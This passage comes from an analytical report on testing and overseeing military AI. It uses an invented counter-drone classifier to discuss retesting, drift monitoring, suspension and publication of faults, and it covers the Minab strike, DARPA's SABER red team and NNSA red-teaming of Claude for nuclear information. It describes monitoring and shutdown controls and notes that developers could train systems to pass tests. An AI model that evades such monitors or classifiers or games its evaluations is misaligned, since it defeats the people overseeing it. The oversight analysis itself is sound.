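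Such a plan needs stricter tests than a single approval does. A version that errs slightly more often than 1 time in 100 still has nearly a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without an error. If the developers produced twelve such versions in a year, the chance that at least one would pass is about

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

or 46 per cent. To hold the yearly chance to 5 per cent, the testers would have to run 543 trials on each version.

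Review by exception, the quickest method, lets updates go ahead unless somebody raises a concern or a measurement crosses a set limit. This is fine for a new colour on a warning light, but it can miss a slow decline in performance. Suppose each of twelve updates raises the share of light aircraft that Hedgerow labels as drones by 0.2 percentage points, taking it from 1 to 3.4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the first increase, testers would need about 43,000 trials of each version. To have the same chance of detecting the total increase, they would need only about 580 trials each of the original and the twelfth update. Testers should therefore compare every update with both the previous version and the version that the force approved.

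Comparing the two versions takes much less work with recordings. The testers could play 10,000 recorded objects to both versions, and because the classifier is deterministic, any difference in the labels comes from the update. If the versions disagree on 40 objects, a person can look at all 40 in an afternoon. If 12 of them are light aircraft that the new version labels as drones, the update should not go to the base. Some live trials are still necessary to test the new version in weather and on drones that the recordings don't include.

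For retraining, approval in advance seems the best of the three methods, provided that the force withholds some of the recordings from the developers. Otherwise the developers could train each version to pass.

### Timing in cyber operations

Lawyers who review cyber weapons have dealt with rapid change for longer. Vestner and Borgesano write in a Lieber Institute post that a tool may need repeated reviews, even during active hostilities, because its surroundings keep changing. They favour the German model, in which the review happens during operational planning and is also linked to the precautions that planners must take anyway. But they want states to be more diligent with AI systems that learn, since the results of the learning may be hard to predict.

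These two recommendations are in tension. A quick review close to the operation works when somebody nearby understands the change. An engineer who adapts a cyber tool to a new target usually knows which lines of code changed, and the tool may be used in only one operation. A retrained Hedgerow classifier could go to twenty bases, and its developers would have to test it to find out how its behaviour had changed. The central reviewers should handle that kind of change.

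### Monitoring, suspension and incident reports

A force needs a record of how a system behaves in service to notice that it has changed. For every object it tracks, Hedgerow would log the time, the software version, the mode and settings, the sensor data and the label. It would also log what the operator saw and did, and any fault or blocked launch. The sensor data takes up the most storage, so the force might keep it permanently only for launches, refused launches and a random sample of other objects.

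Drift is a gradual mismatch between a model and the conditions it works in. It is hard to measure directly because nobody confirms whether Hedgerow's labels were right, so the monitoring team can start with indirect signs. Suppose the classifier labeled 4 per cent of objects "unknown" in trials. In a week with 1,000 objects, the team would expect about 40 unknowns, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 58. If the first week of snow brings 75, something is wrong, and the team can switch off automatic mode while it investigates.

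A classifier that mislabels objects with confidence would not trigger this alarm, so the team also needs an independent record of what was there, such as the airstrip's log of take-offs and landings. If the log shows a light aircraft at 10.42 and Hedgerow recorded a drone in the same place at that time, the team has found an error even though nobody fired.

While in normal mode, Hedgerow could also record which objects it would have attacked in automatic mode. Engineers call this running in shadow. With 50 light aircraft passing each week, six weeks would provide 300 observations of crewed aircraft, five times as many as the summer trials. These would be weaker evidence than 300 separate trials if the same dozen aircraft kept flying past, and six quiet weeks would not test Hedgerow against a mass attack.

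The Department of Defense requires AI systems to be "governable", which includes being able to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. That ability is of little use unless someone has the authority to use it. The operator should be able to stop automatic mode at once, and the base commander should be able to keep it off. Because every copy of the classifier shares the same faults, someone outside the base also needs the power to suspend a version everywhere. The reviewing lawyer should be able to ask for a suspension if a condition of use no longer holds. Restoring the mode should be harder than stopping it, and should require a written explanation of the cause and the consent of whoever originally approved the mode. Switching off a defence is also dangerous, so whoever suspends the mode should name the fallback, which for Hedgerow would usually be operator approval.

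Incident reports have to reach the people whose conclusions they affect. Suppose that in a real attack an operator takes 12 seconds to stop a wrong launch because two alarms sounded at once. The testers should add the double alarm to their drills, and the lawyer should review the finding on precautions, which relied on 59 drills with one kind of fault. The reports should also include near misses. If an operator refuses a recommended launch at a light aircraft, the shift may see nothing to report because nobody was hurt, but in automatic mode the system could have acted on the same label and killed the pilot.

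(Whether forces carry out this kind of monitoring is a question for a later section.)

### The September 2026 software instruction

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration prefers to call the Department of War, has rules on part of this. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed an instruction on 31 August 2026 that took effect on 8 September. *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026) covers software ranging from code embedded in equipment to commercial online services. Software still in research or prototyping is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

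Many developers use automated pipelines, which build and check a program whenever its code changes. Operational testers, who judge whether equipment works for ordinary users in realistic conditions, have traditionally done much of their work near the end of development. Under the instruction, they must connect their evaluations to the pipeline, plan early and observe development. They must also accept validated automated tests and data from systems in use as evidence, if these are realistic enough. Programmes still need independent government testers to run periodic cyber tests, because automation supplies only part of the evidence.

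For Hedgerow, the developers' pipeline could replay the 10,000 recordings after every change and send the results straight to the operational testers. The testers would then use their days on the range to test whatever the recordings cannot cover.

For each AI capability, the department's components must define measurable benchmarks, meet them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. This requirement sets no level at which a programme must stop using the software, so each programme has to choose one.

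Software teams must also record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". Read literally, this covers the AI used to write or test a program and, less clearly, the model running inside the finished product. The stated purpose, to make "AI-driven components" traceable, supports including that model. A force that wants to investigate accidents needs it included, because an investigator will first want to know which version was running at the time.

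The instruction has no section on the legal review of weapons. Other policies still require that review, so programmes have to connect it to the pipeline themselves. Hedgerow's pipeline could hold back any release that changes a label on a crewed aircraft until the lawyer has seen the results.

### The counter-drone memorandum

In his memorandum of 28 September, Hegseth treats delay as a danger. Much of the delay he targets has little to do with weapons law. According to ExecutiveGov, officials have 30 days to set up a single process for approving connections to military networks, which should cut the wait for tested systems to days or weeks. They must also recommend ways to speed up permission to use radio frequencies. Each obstacle gets an owner and a deadline, and a commander who has waited 30 days for an answer must notify Hegseth's front office.

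The time limit on legal reviews is somewhat flexible, since the Pentagon's announcement, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, gives it as "generally within 10 days". The announcement also says that the memorandum does not change the rules on using counter-drone systems in operations or authorise violations of law. The changes Vincent found in the corrected copy of 5 November concern which legal office coordinates the work, so the 10-day aim presumably stands.

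There is a strong case for treating delay as a risk. In the earlier invented test, Hedgerow's crew stopped 60 drones in 100 unaided and 80 with the system's recommendations. At those rates, if 50 drones attacked the base during a two-month wait for paperwork, 20 would get through, compared with 10 if the system were in use. Reusing earlier approvals shortens the wait and can also spread warnings between bases. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the memorandum as making the counter-drone task force a repository for "common hazard assessments" and "approved mitigation measures". If one base discovers that debris scatters further than expected, the others could find out before they have an accident.

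Deciding when two cases are alike is difficult. According to the announcement, the rule against repeating safety reviews applies when the system, its configuration and its use case all match. The rule doesn't mention location, so an official could treat "defending a base against small drones" as the same use case at the desert base described earlier and at a base beside a town. The time the launcher takes to lock and most of the red team's findings about the classifier should carry over from one base to another, but the false-alarm rate, the debris limits and the arrangements with local pilots would not carry over.

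New sensors could also go unchecked. The memorandum exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review, ExecutiveGov reports. This exemption is reasonable for a microphone that alerts a guard. But replacing a camera that feeds Hedgerow's classifier can change which objects the system attacks, so the lawyers should treat the replacement as a change to the weapon.

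An interim approval can let a base use part of a system before there is enough evidence to approve all of it. For example, a second base could receive Hedgerow in normal mode straight away, with automatic mode running only in shadow. After six weeks, the lawyer would have local evidence about light aircraft, and the base would have had most of the protection throughout. The approval should expire on a fixed date, because a temporary permission that nobody has to renew tends to become permanent.

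The paperwork may make officials more likely to approve requests. Anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to the task force, but neither ExecutiveGov nor the Pentagon's announcement mentions a similar duty to explain an approval. It is unclear whether suspending a system counts as denying a request. An officer who suspects a fault should not have to work that out before suspending the system, so the Pentagon should explicitly exempt safety suspensions from the explanation requirement.

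### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

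The school building once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Military Times reported that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall separating it from the compound since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website, but American intelligence databases still listed the site as military. An analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. This account comes from The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry.

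The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps planners choose targets. Military Times reported that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets. In March, former officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied Maven with outdated data. Bloomberg later also blamed the data, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. But officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

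These accounts can all be true, since people may have kept bad records and then trusted the software to catch the mistake. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. If so, the software played a larger part, but it is still unclear whether Maven proposed the site or ranked one already on a list. The published reporting does not establish that AI decided on the attack by itself. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October, while the inquiry was still unpublished, that he believed a person had made the final decision.

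Even if he is right, the person may have had little chance to find the error. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many teams presumably worked at once and had prepared some targets in advance. In a non-binding report, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

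Retesting after updates would not necessarily have prevented this, because the site had changed while its record stayed the same. A better safeguard would be to give every target record an expiry date, after which nobody could use the record until someone had rechecked the site. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Those tools need testing too. Testers could plant 100 outdated records among 1,000 and count how many the tools flag, and how many up-to-date records they flag by mistake. They should then repeat the test with analysts, who may check less carefully once they know software is checking too.

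To establish what part AI played at Minab, investigators would need several records from the system:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Origin and date of the target entry, with every later edit | Whether the site came from a person or from Maven, and who could have corrected it |
| Versions of Maven and its language model in use that day | Which software to examine |
| Rankings, recommendations and warnings on the screen | Whether Maven presented old information as current |
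| Names, times and actions of everyone who reviewed the target | Whether anybody checked it, and for how long |
| Links to other databases | Why the analyst's note never arrived |

With a saved copy of the software, investigators could also rerun the recommendation with the old entry and with a corrected one. If Maven dropped the site after the correction, the old entry probably caused the recommendation. If it still recommended the site, the software had a fault of its own. Because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, investigators would have to run each test many times. They would also need the original model, which a commercial supplier may have withdrawn unless the contract requires it to keep a copy. Investigators would have to ask the staff what they believed Maven was checking for them, since rerunning the software could not show that.

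## What can be published without helping an attacker?

No force would publish all the records that investigators of the Minab strike would need. But outsiders need much less to judge a force's checks, and most of the facts that show whether a test was sound are of little use to someone trying to defeat the weapon.

### What to release and what to hold back

For Hedgerow, the base might divide the facts like this:

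| What to publish | What a reader can judge from it | Related detail to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the modes and uses that testers covered | Whether the tests match the way the base will use the system | Settings and the exact firing zone |
| Method: range trials, red team, drills | Whether the tests could have found serious faults | Any attack that worked |
| Independence: who ran the tests and who paid | Whether the testers had a reason to be lenient | Names of individual testers |
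| Number of trials | How much a clean result proves | Results for each kind of weather and light |
| Severity classes | How bad the failures were | The sensor gaps behind them |
| Decision | Whether the findings changed anything | The thresholds that trigger a fail-safe |
| Unresolved limits | What the testers still don't know | The crew's tactics for coping in the meantime |

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges how weapons perform in realistic conditions, and it has published much of this kind of information. FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports* (2026) describes the office's finding that only one of three tests of a new Navy missile succeeded in the 2025 fiscal year. In one of the failures, safety staff had to end the flight. An adversary could conclude that the missile was unreliable, but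 would learn little about how to stop it.

Gaps in test data can also be made public. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026), DOT&E did not have enough data to judge whether the Army's Dark Eagle missile was effective or could withstand a cyber-attack. The office did not expect to have enough until after tests end in March 2027. The Army had said it planned to field the missile in 2026, so readers could see that soldiers might receive it before DOT&E could judge how well it worked.

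Some limits are harder to publish. Hedgerow's lawyers have barred automatic mode while the nearby airstrip is open. Local pilots would like to know that, but so would an enemy, because a mass attack during opening hours would meet a weaker defence. The base could instead promise to close the airspace before it uses any mode that could endanger civilian aircraft. Pilots would then learn how the base protects them without the enemy learning when automatic mode is unavailable. Rewording would not work for the snow ban described earlier.

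### Harmless facts that add up

A fact that is safe to publish by itself may reveal a secret when combined with other public facts. Suppose the base announces one autumn that Hedgerow made no errors in 60 trials with light aircraft. A year later, it reports a total of 6 errors in 100 trials. Subtracting the first result from the second shows that all 6 errors occurred in the 40 new trials. The base had also warned local pilots about trials in January, and public weather records show snow on the ground all that month. From these sources, an enemy could guess that Hedgerow has trouble in snow.

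A press officer who clears one fact at a time is likely to miss this. Suppose an enemy starts with 32 combinations of weather, light and season in which Hedgerow might fail, and each new fact rules out half of those that remain. Five facts are enough to identify the right one:

32 × (1/2)⁵ = 1

The base can make subtraction harder by pooling trials from several seasons and giving ranges instead of exact counts. But pooling would also hide from the townspeople that the latest results were much worse than the earlier ones.

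Before releasing a new fact, the base could give a few reviewers everything already public and ask them to work out the weakness, first without the new fact and then with it. If they succeed only with the new fact, the base should withhold it. This check can miss a harmful fact, because an enemy may have intelligence that the reviewers lack.

AI makes it easier to collect and compare scattered facts, and it may also make more of them available. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on a trial of software that would help officials decide what to classify. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that an adversary might piece together sensitive information from separately declassified data, and that automation could speed up such releases. But he thought most of the information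 is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. Classifying too much can also do harm, since allies who need the information may receive it late or never. The Air Force, which developed the software, blamed the existing manual process for frequent over-classification.

### One finding in three versions

Suppose that Hedgerow's January trials produced the following finding, which is invented like the rest of the example. The test team's version reads:

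> In automatic mode, with a dummy launcher, software version 3.2 labelled 6 of 40 light aircraft flying over snow as drones. The errors occurred in low sun, and five of the six involved the same camera. The operator stopped four of the six launches in time. This failure is in the most serious class. The probable cause is too few winter pictures in the training data. Automatic mode should stay off when there is snow on the ground until the developer has retrained the classifier and we have repeated the trials.

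A legislature's cleared committee, whose members may read secret documents, receives a shorter account:

> In winter trials, Hedgerow's automatic mode treated 6 of 40 light aircraft as drones. The operator stopped four of the six launches in time. In service, the other two could have killed the people on board. The base has suspended automatic mode in those weather conditions, which leaves the base weaker against a mass attack. The repair will cost $3 million, and the testers, who are independent of the project office, plan to repeat the trials by March.

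The committee can still work out that the true error rate in those conditions is probably between about 6 and 30 per cent, far above the permitted 1 per cent. It can also ask why the base accepted Hedgerow before anyone had tested it in winter. But an engineer reading the full version might suspect a faulty camera rather than the training data, in which case the $3 million would pay for the wrong repair. The committee cannot raise that doubt because its version leaves out the detail about the camera.

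The public version is shorter still:

> This year, independent testers found a fault in Hedgerow that could kill civilians, which puts it in the most serious class. The base has restricted the system until the developer repairs the fault and the testers repeat their trials. The base will close the airspace before using any mode that could endanger civilian aircraft. Testing does not yet cover every condition in which the base may need the system.

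The townspeople learn that the testers found a serious problem and that the base acted on it. They cannot tell whether Hedgerow mislabelled 1 aircraft in 7 or 1 in 1,000, or whether the restriction still applies. The base could also say that the error rate exceeded the permitted limit, which would tell the town that Hedgerow had failed a requirement without revealing when it makes errors.

A short version can also mislead without containing a false statement. "Hedgerow correctly labelled 94 of 100 light aircraft" would be true but would omit that every error came from the winter trials. Someone who has read all three versions should therefore confirm in writing that the shorter ones are fair.

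### The Pentagon's restricted test reports

DOT&E tried tiered reporting in January 2022, when it split its annual report in two for the first time. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs' performance, flaws* (2022) explains that the fuller version, which only Congress and Pentagon staff received, contained "controlled unclassified information", which officials keep from the public although it is not secret. DOT&E removed information on 22 programmes from the public version. For the CH-53K helicopter, which had needed repairs for more than 100 technical flaws, the public version contained a description of the aircraft and a list of test events.

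Raymond O'Toole, then DOT&E's acting head, said that some of the information "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands". He let the armed services decide which facts about each weapon to restrict. This is a serious weakness in a tiered system, because a service that has bought a troubled weapon can decide whether the public learns about its problems.

The restricted version soon leaked. Breaking Defense (2022) found that its section on the F-35 fighter contained little that would surprise people who followed the programme closely. Inside Defense covered the document's release by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. According to POGO, the section gave the fleet's average availability as 61 per cent, below the Pentagon's own goal. That figure would help an enemy estimate how many F-35s could fly, but it would also show taxpayers that the programme was doing badly.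 Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an official restricted such a number because it was militarily useful or because it was embarrassing.

Congress tightened the law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires that when DOT&E sends Congress a classified or controlled report, it also send a version that needs no protection at the same time. The following month, the office went back to a single public report. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) reports that the office's director, Nickolas Guertin, still defended the earlier arrangement, arguing that two documents had let him tell Congress and the Pentagon more.

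The new report disclosed some of the performance details that DOT&E had restricted a year earlier for the Army's combat goggles, known as IVAS. The goggles had shown no improvement on faults found in earlier tests. Troops did consistently better in simulated missions with their existing equipment, and most reported at least one symptom such as dizziness or nausea. Senator Elizabeth Warren had predicted that officials would abuse the restriction to hide failures. The findings are consistent with her prediction, but they do not establish why the details were restricted.

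On 30 July 2026 the office went much further and withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public access. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that readers now need a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon relied on the combination argument, saying that adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Officials had also withheld the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) yearly audit of the F-35 from the public for the first time in more than 20 years.

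The argument is sound in principle, as Hedgerow's 60 and 100 trials show, but it is a weak reason to withdraw reports that have been public for years. POGO (2026) found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, with only the links removed, and it posted its own copies. Any competent foreign intelligence service had probably saved the files already, so the removal mostly affects readers who had not. The argument could also justify withholding almost any fact, since almost any fact can be combined with others.

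Restricting public access to the reports may also be unlawful. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight pointed to a 2011 law that requires the Pentagon to post unclassified reports to Congress online. The Pentagon replied that authorised personnel still have access, which does not address his objection. It is unclear whether the law covers reports issued before it was passed.

Secrecy is easier to defend when a fault has not been fixed. Closing a gap in a sensor may take years, and until then crews could face an enemy who had read about it. Staff may also write more candidly if they know a finding will not make the news. But Warren and Representative Donald Norcross told Hegseth that public reports help get critical faults fixed before they injure or kill service members, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). A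 project office may well repair a fault sooner if voters can read about it.

There is little evidence that publishing faults helps attackers, or that it forces repairs. An enemy who used a test report would not announce it, and a project office would rarely admit that publicity had forced a repair. Both arguments are compatible with a rule that the military always publishes a fault's severity and the decision about it, but withholds the cause at least until it has repaired the fault.

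### Assessors with full access

DOT&E gives the public a source of information other than the service that owns the weapon. By law, its director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can see any Pentagon record needed for the job, and can send observers to operational tests. The director can take concerns straight to the defence secretary without anyone's approval. The services may comment on the annual report, but their comments go in an appendix.

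An assessor with these powers could confirm that the public version of Hedgerow's finding fairly summarises the full one. The public would still have to trust the assessor, and few people have both the clearance and the expertise without having worked for the force or its suppliers. A legally independent assessor also needs staff. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth ordered DOT&E's authorised civilian positions cut from 126 to 30. Legislators with clearance cannot repeat what they read, so a committee member who learns of the two late stops cannot warn the pilots at the airstrip.

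Assessors can tell the public more by combining results from many systems. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published before the withdrawal, counts 43 reports completed in the year, including a classified assessment of missile defence and 28 evaluations of individual systems. The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. It gave general reasons for the shortfalls, such as unvalidated computer models, safety restrictions, and networks that cyber testers were not allowed to access. It found 4 of 11 systems (36 per cent) operationally effective, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years.

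These totals help Congress see whether testing is working well without exposing any one weapon. But 11 systems are too few to establish that weapons got worse, since chance alone could easily produce a drop from 53 to 36 per cent. A soldier also cannot tell from the totals whether her weapon was among the four.

Another way to protect a finding is to delay publication while it is dangerous. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Needs Overarching Munitions Plan, GAO Says* describes an audit of American munitions that the GAO issued in classified form on 24 September, before the new report that the article covers. Delay seems well suited to AI because systems can change quickly, but a fault may survive the changes. A system updated monthly would be on its seventh version when a finding about the first came out six months later, and all seven may have the same fault. A report in the sixth month would also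 come too late for legislators who voted on Hedgerow's budget in the second.

### How SABER divides its work

Research on attacks is harder to share, because a successful result is a means of attack. DARPA's SABER programme is classified at the Secret level, but DARPA told bidders that "likely a good amount" of the research between exercises could take place in unclassified settings. The exercises involve at least controlled unclassified information and probably more. This division follows a security classification guide, which sets out the facts that need protection.

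Permanent residents of the United States may do some of the work if their employer keeps them away from the classified parts. Techniques classified above Secret are out of scope. This presumably makes it easier to share everything within the red team, as DARPA intends, but it also means the exercises will not measure the most closely guarded attacks.

The division appears to let contractors develop general methods in ordinary laboratories while keeping the methods' effects on a particular vehicle secret. Anyone can read the programme's schedule and scoring formula, so outsiders can criticise how DARPA measures success. But DARPA may never publish the scores, and without them outsiders can't check whether its red team succeeded.

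Contractors may also practise on a stand-in that resembles the vehicle or drone under test. DARPA said it might supply one but advised contractors to have their own ready. A stand-in lets more people work on the problem, but an attack that works on it may fail on the real system. A closer match would make the results more reliable and a published attack more dangerous. The invented scenarios described earlier involve a similar trade-off.

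SABER's red team will report its findings privately to the owners of the systems. The owners can then repair the faults, but nobody else can tell whether they have done so. Researchers who find flaws in commercial software often address this problem by giving the developer a deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publishing. A force could hardly threaten to publish a working attack on its own air defences, but it could send any serious fault still unrepaired after 90 days to the legislature's cleared committee.

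### Nuclear-risk tests of Claude

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has shared the results of secret tests with a commercial developer. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude in April 2024 to find out whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons. They worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for one of the most advanced models.

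After a year of tests, the agency gave the company a list of indicators that help separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. The company used the list to build a classifier that flags suspicious conversations. To protect users' privacy, the partners tested it on more than 300 invented prompts instead of real conversations. The agency then checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly, FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports. The published result was 96 per cent accuracy in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

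The public therefore knows who ran the tests, how long the red-teaming lasted, roughly how many prompts the partners used and how well the classifier scored. The published accounts omit the indicators and prompts, which would help someone evade the classifier. Anthropic said in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it would share the approach with other developers through an industry body. A force could report on a decision-support system in much the same way, by publishing the score without the test questions.

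Outsiders can learn less from the score than it may seem. If it comes from those 300 or so prompts, the classifier got about 12 of them wrong. Like an overall score for Hedgerow, it does not separate dangerous errors, such as missing someone trying to build a bomb, from minor ones, such as flagging a medical student. The agency that wrote the indicators also marked the answers, so a mistaken assumption in the list could have gone unnoticed, and outsiders cannot repeat the test to check without the prompts. The score also measures the classifier, not Claude, so it does not show whether the red team ever got Claude to reveal anything dangerous.

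### Publishing the procedure alone

A force that will not publish results can still explain how it conducts its checks. In their 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja recommend this for legal reviews. They argue that openness about how states carry out reviews helps build confidence between them, "even if their results cannot be revealed". They want international initiatives on military AI to consider such openness.

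This middle position has clear advantages. Nobody could defeat Hedgerow by knowing that two lawyers must sign its review, and an ally that reads the procedure can copy it or point out a missing step. But a force can publish an excellent procedure and ignore it, or follow every step and still approve every system. To help reveal either problem, the force could publish how many reviews it completed each year, how many led to conditions of use and how many ended in refusal.

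The Pentagon has published the procedure for its senior review of autonomous weapons, including a flowchart, but it will not say which weapons have been through it. In March 2019, a spokesperson did say that none had yet needed the review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that campaigners who asked about the history of the process after the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023 got no such answer. DefenseScoop later asked whether withholding this information was official policy and got no explanation. One senior official told the outlet that the review process had started under the new directive, but that the details were "not unclassified".

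Officials have a legitimate reason for refusing to answer, because naming a weapon could reveal a secret programme. If they said "none" whenever that was true and "no comment" otherwise, "no comment" would reveal that at least one weapon had undergone the review. Refusing therefore protects secrecy only if they do it every time. They did answer in 2019, so people may guess from their later silence that some weapon has since undergone the review. That guess may be wrong, because a change of officials or press policy could also explain the silence.

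The Pentagon could publish a yearly total of reviews without naming any weapon. It could release the total a year late and as a range, such as "one to five", and give the full list to cleared committees in Congress. Legislators and the public would then know whether officials use the review at all, and a separate total for waivers would show whether they routinely skip it. Even a range could reveal something if only one likely candidate were publicly known, so someone should check each year's figure against public information before it is released.

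## Are these checks carried out, and can they stop a system?

Without yearly totals of that kind, outsiders rely mainly on auditors to learn whether the Pentagon follows its own rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, can question officials and read internal documents. Between December 2025 and October 2026, it published studies of the Pentagon's AI guidelines, independent test office and written testing policies.

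### Ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines what the Pentagon calls "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense added six tenets, which call for measures including department-wide oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 tasks and assigned them to offices across the department.

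GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the armed services and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. Some of the projects recognise targets, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. A report by the US public radio network NPR, carried by KJZZ, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) give the main answers:

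| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements aligned with the tenets | 4 said theirs were not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Bodies to oversee AI | 9 had set them up or begun to |

The six offices in the first row that reported risks may have looked harder than the four that reported none. A system for picking out targets would be very unusual if it posed no operational risk, so those four offices may deserve more attention than the other six.

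The answer about requirements describes what is in the projects' documents. EconoTimes words it more strongly than NPR, reporting that in four projects no requirements at all matched the tenets. Under either wording, a project could leave the tenets out of its documents and still test well. For example, the requirements for Hedgerow, the fictional counter-drone system, might never mention Responsible AI but still specify that an operator must be able to stop a launch within 10 seconds. They might also cite all six tenets without setting a time limit.

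The answers on monitoring are harder to excuse. Monitoring needs logs, storage and staff, which are much cheaper to plan for at the start than to add later. An official who does not know whether anyone will monitor a system has probably not budgeted for monitoring. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of these officials may still have had time to find out.

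GAO's survey establishes that these gaps exist in some projects, but not how common they are. GAO cautioned that ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had picked its ten at random, 3 in 10 would be consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. It did not pick them at random, so even that range is unreliable. The officials surveyed were also describing their own work, and they answered between June and August 2025, before the 2026 orders to speed up.

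Two of the written responses describe problems that project staff might not be able to solve with more effort. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the study by the news site Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much weapons work takes place. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data or algorithms. Without that information, a tester cannot easily tell whether a classifier's training pictures included any snow.

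### Three people for a department

The tenets have little force of their own. Czyz told NPR they come from a memo, which has less authority than a formal department instruction. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the armed services and agencies carry it out. The office's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help them, had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured.

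The services have asked for help, so a small central staff may not be enough. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that six of the ten components said sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets. The council set up for that purpose did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four components ran into problems that they thought colleagues could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was trying to set up its own oversight and had trouble finding out how others had done it.

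As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete. This count does not show whether the unfinished tasks were minor or included the main work on testing.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but it had carried out neither by 22 October. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations, one on who does what in AI and the other on identifying its AI workforce. An earlier GAO study cited a national commission that in 2021 called the shortage of AI talent one of the greatest obstacles to the country's readiness.

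Britain has an outside source of criticism that the American arrangement seems to lack. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes an ethics panel, founded in 2021, that gives the ministry "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge", but the description includes no power to refuse a system.

### The test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that has done most to tell the public about faulty weapons, now covers fewer weapons. A GAO study released on 30 June 2026 examined the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route that lets the armed services skip some of the usual steps. Defense News reports that as of February DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on that route. Congress had given it $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year specifically to oversee more of them.

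Each service has its own test organisation, which may still test the other 95 or so, but an office independent of the service is probably not checking those tests. The fast track falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate, and some DOT&E staff warned GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid tests the law requires.

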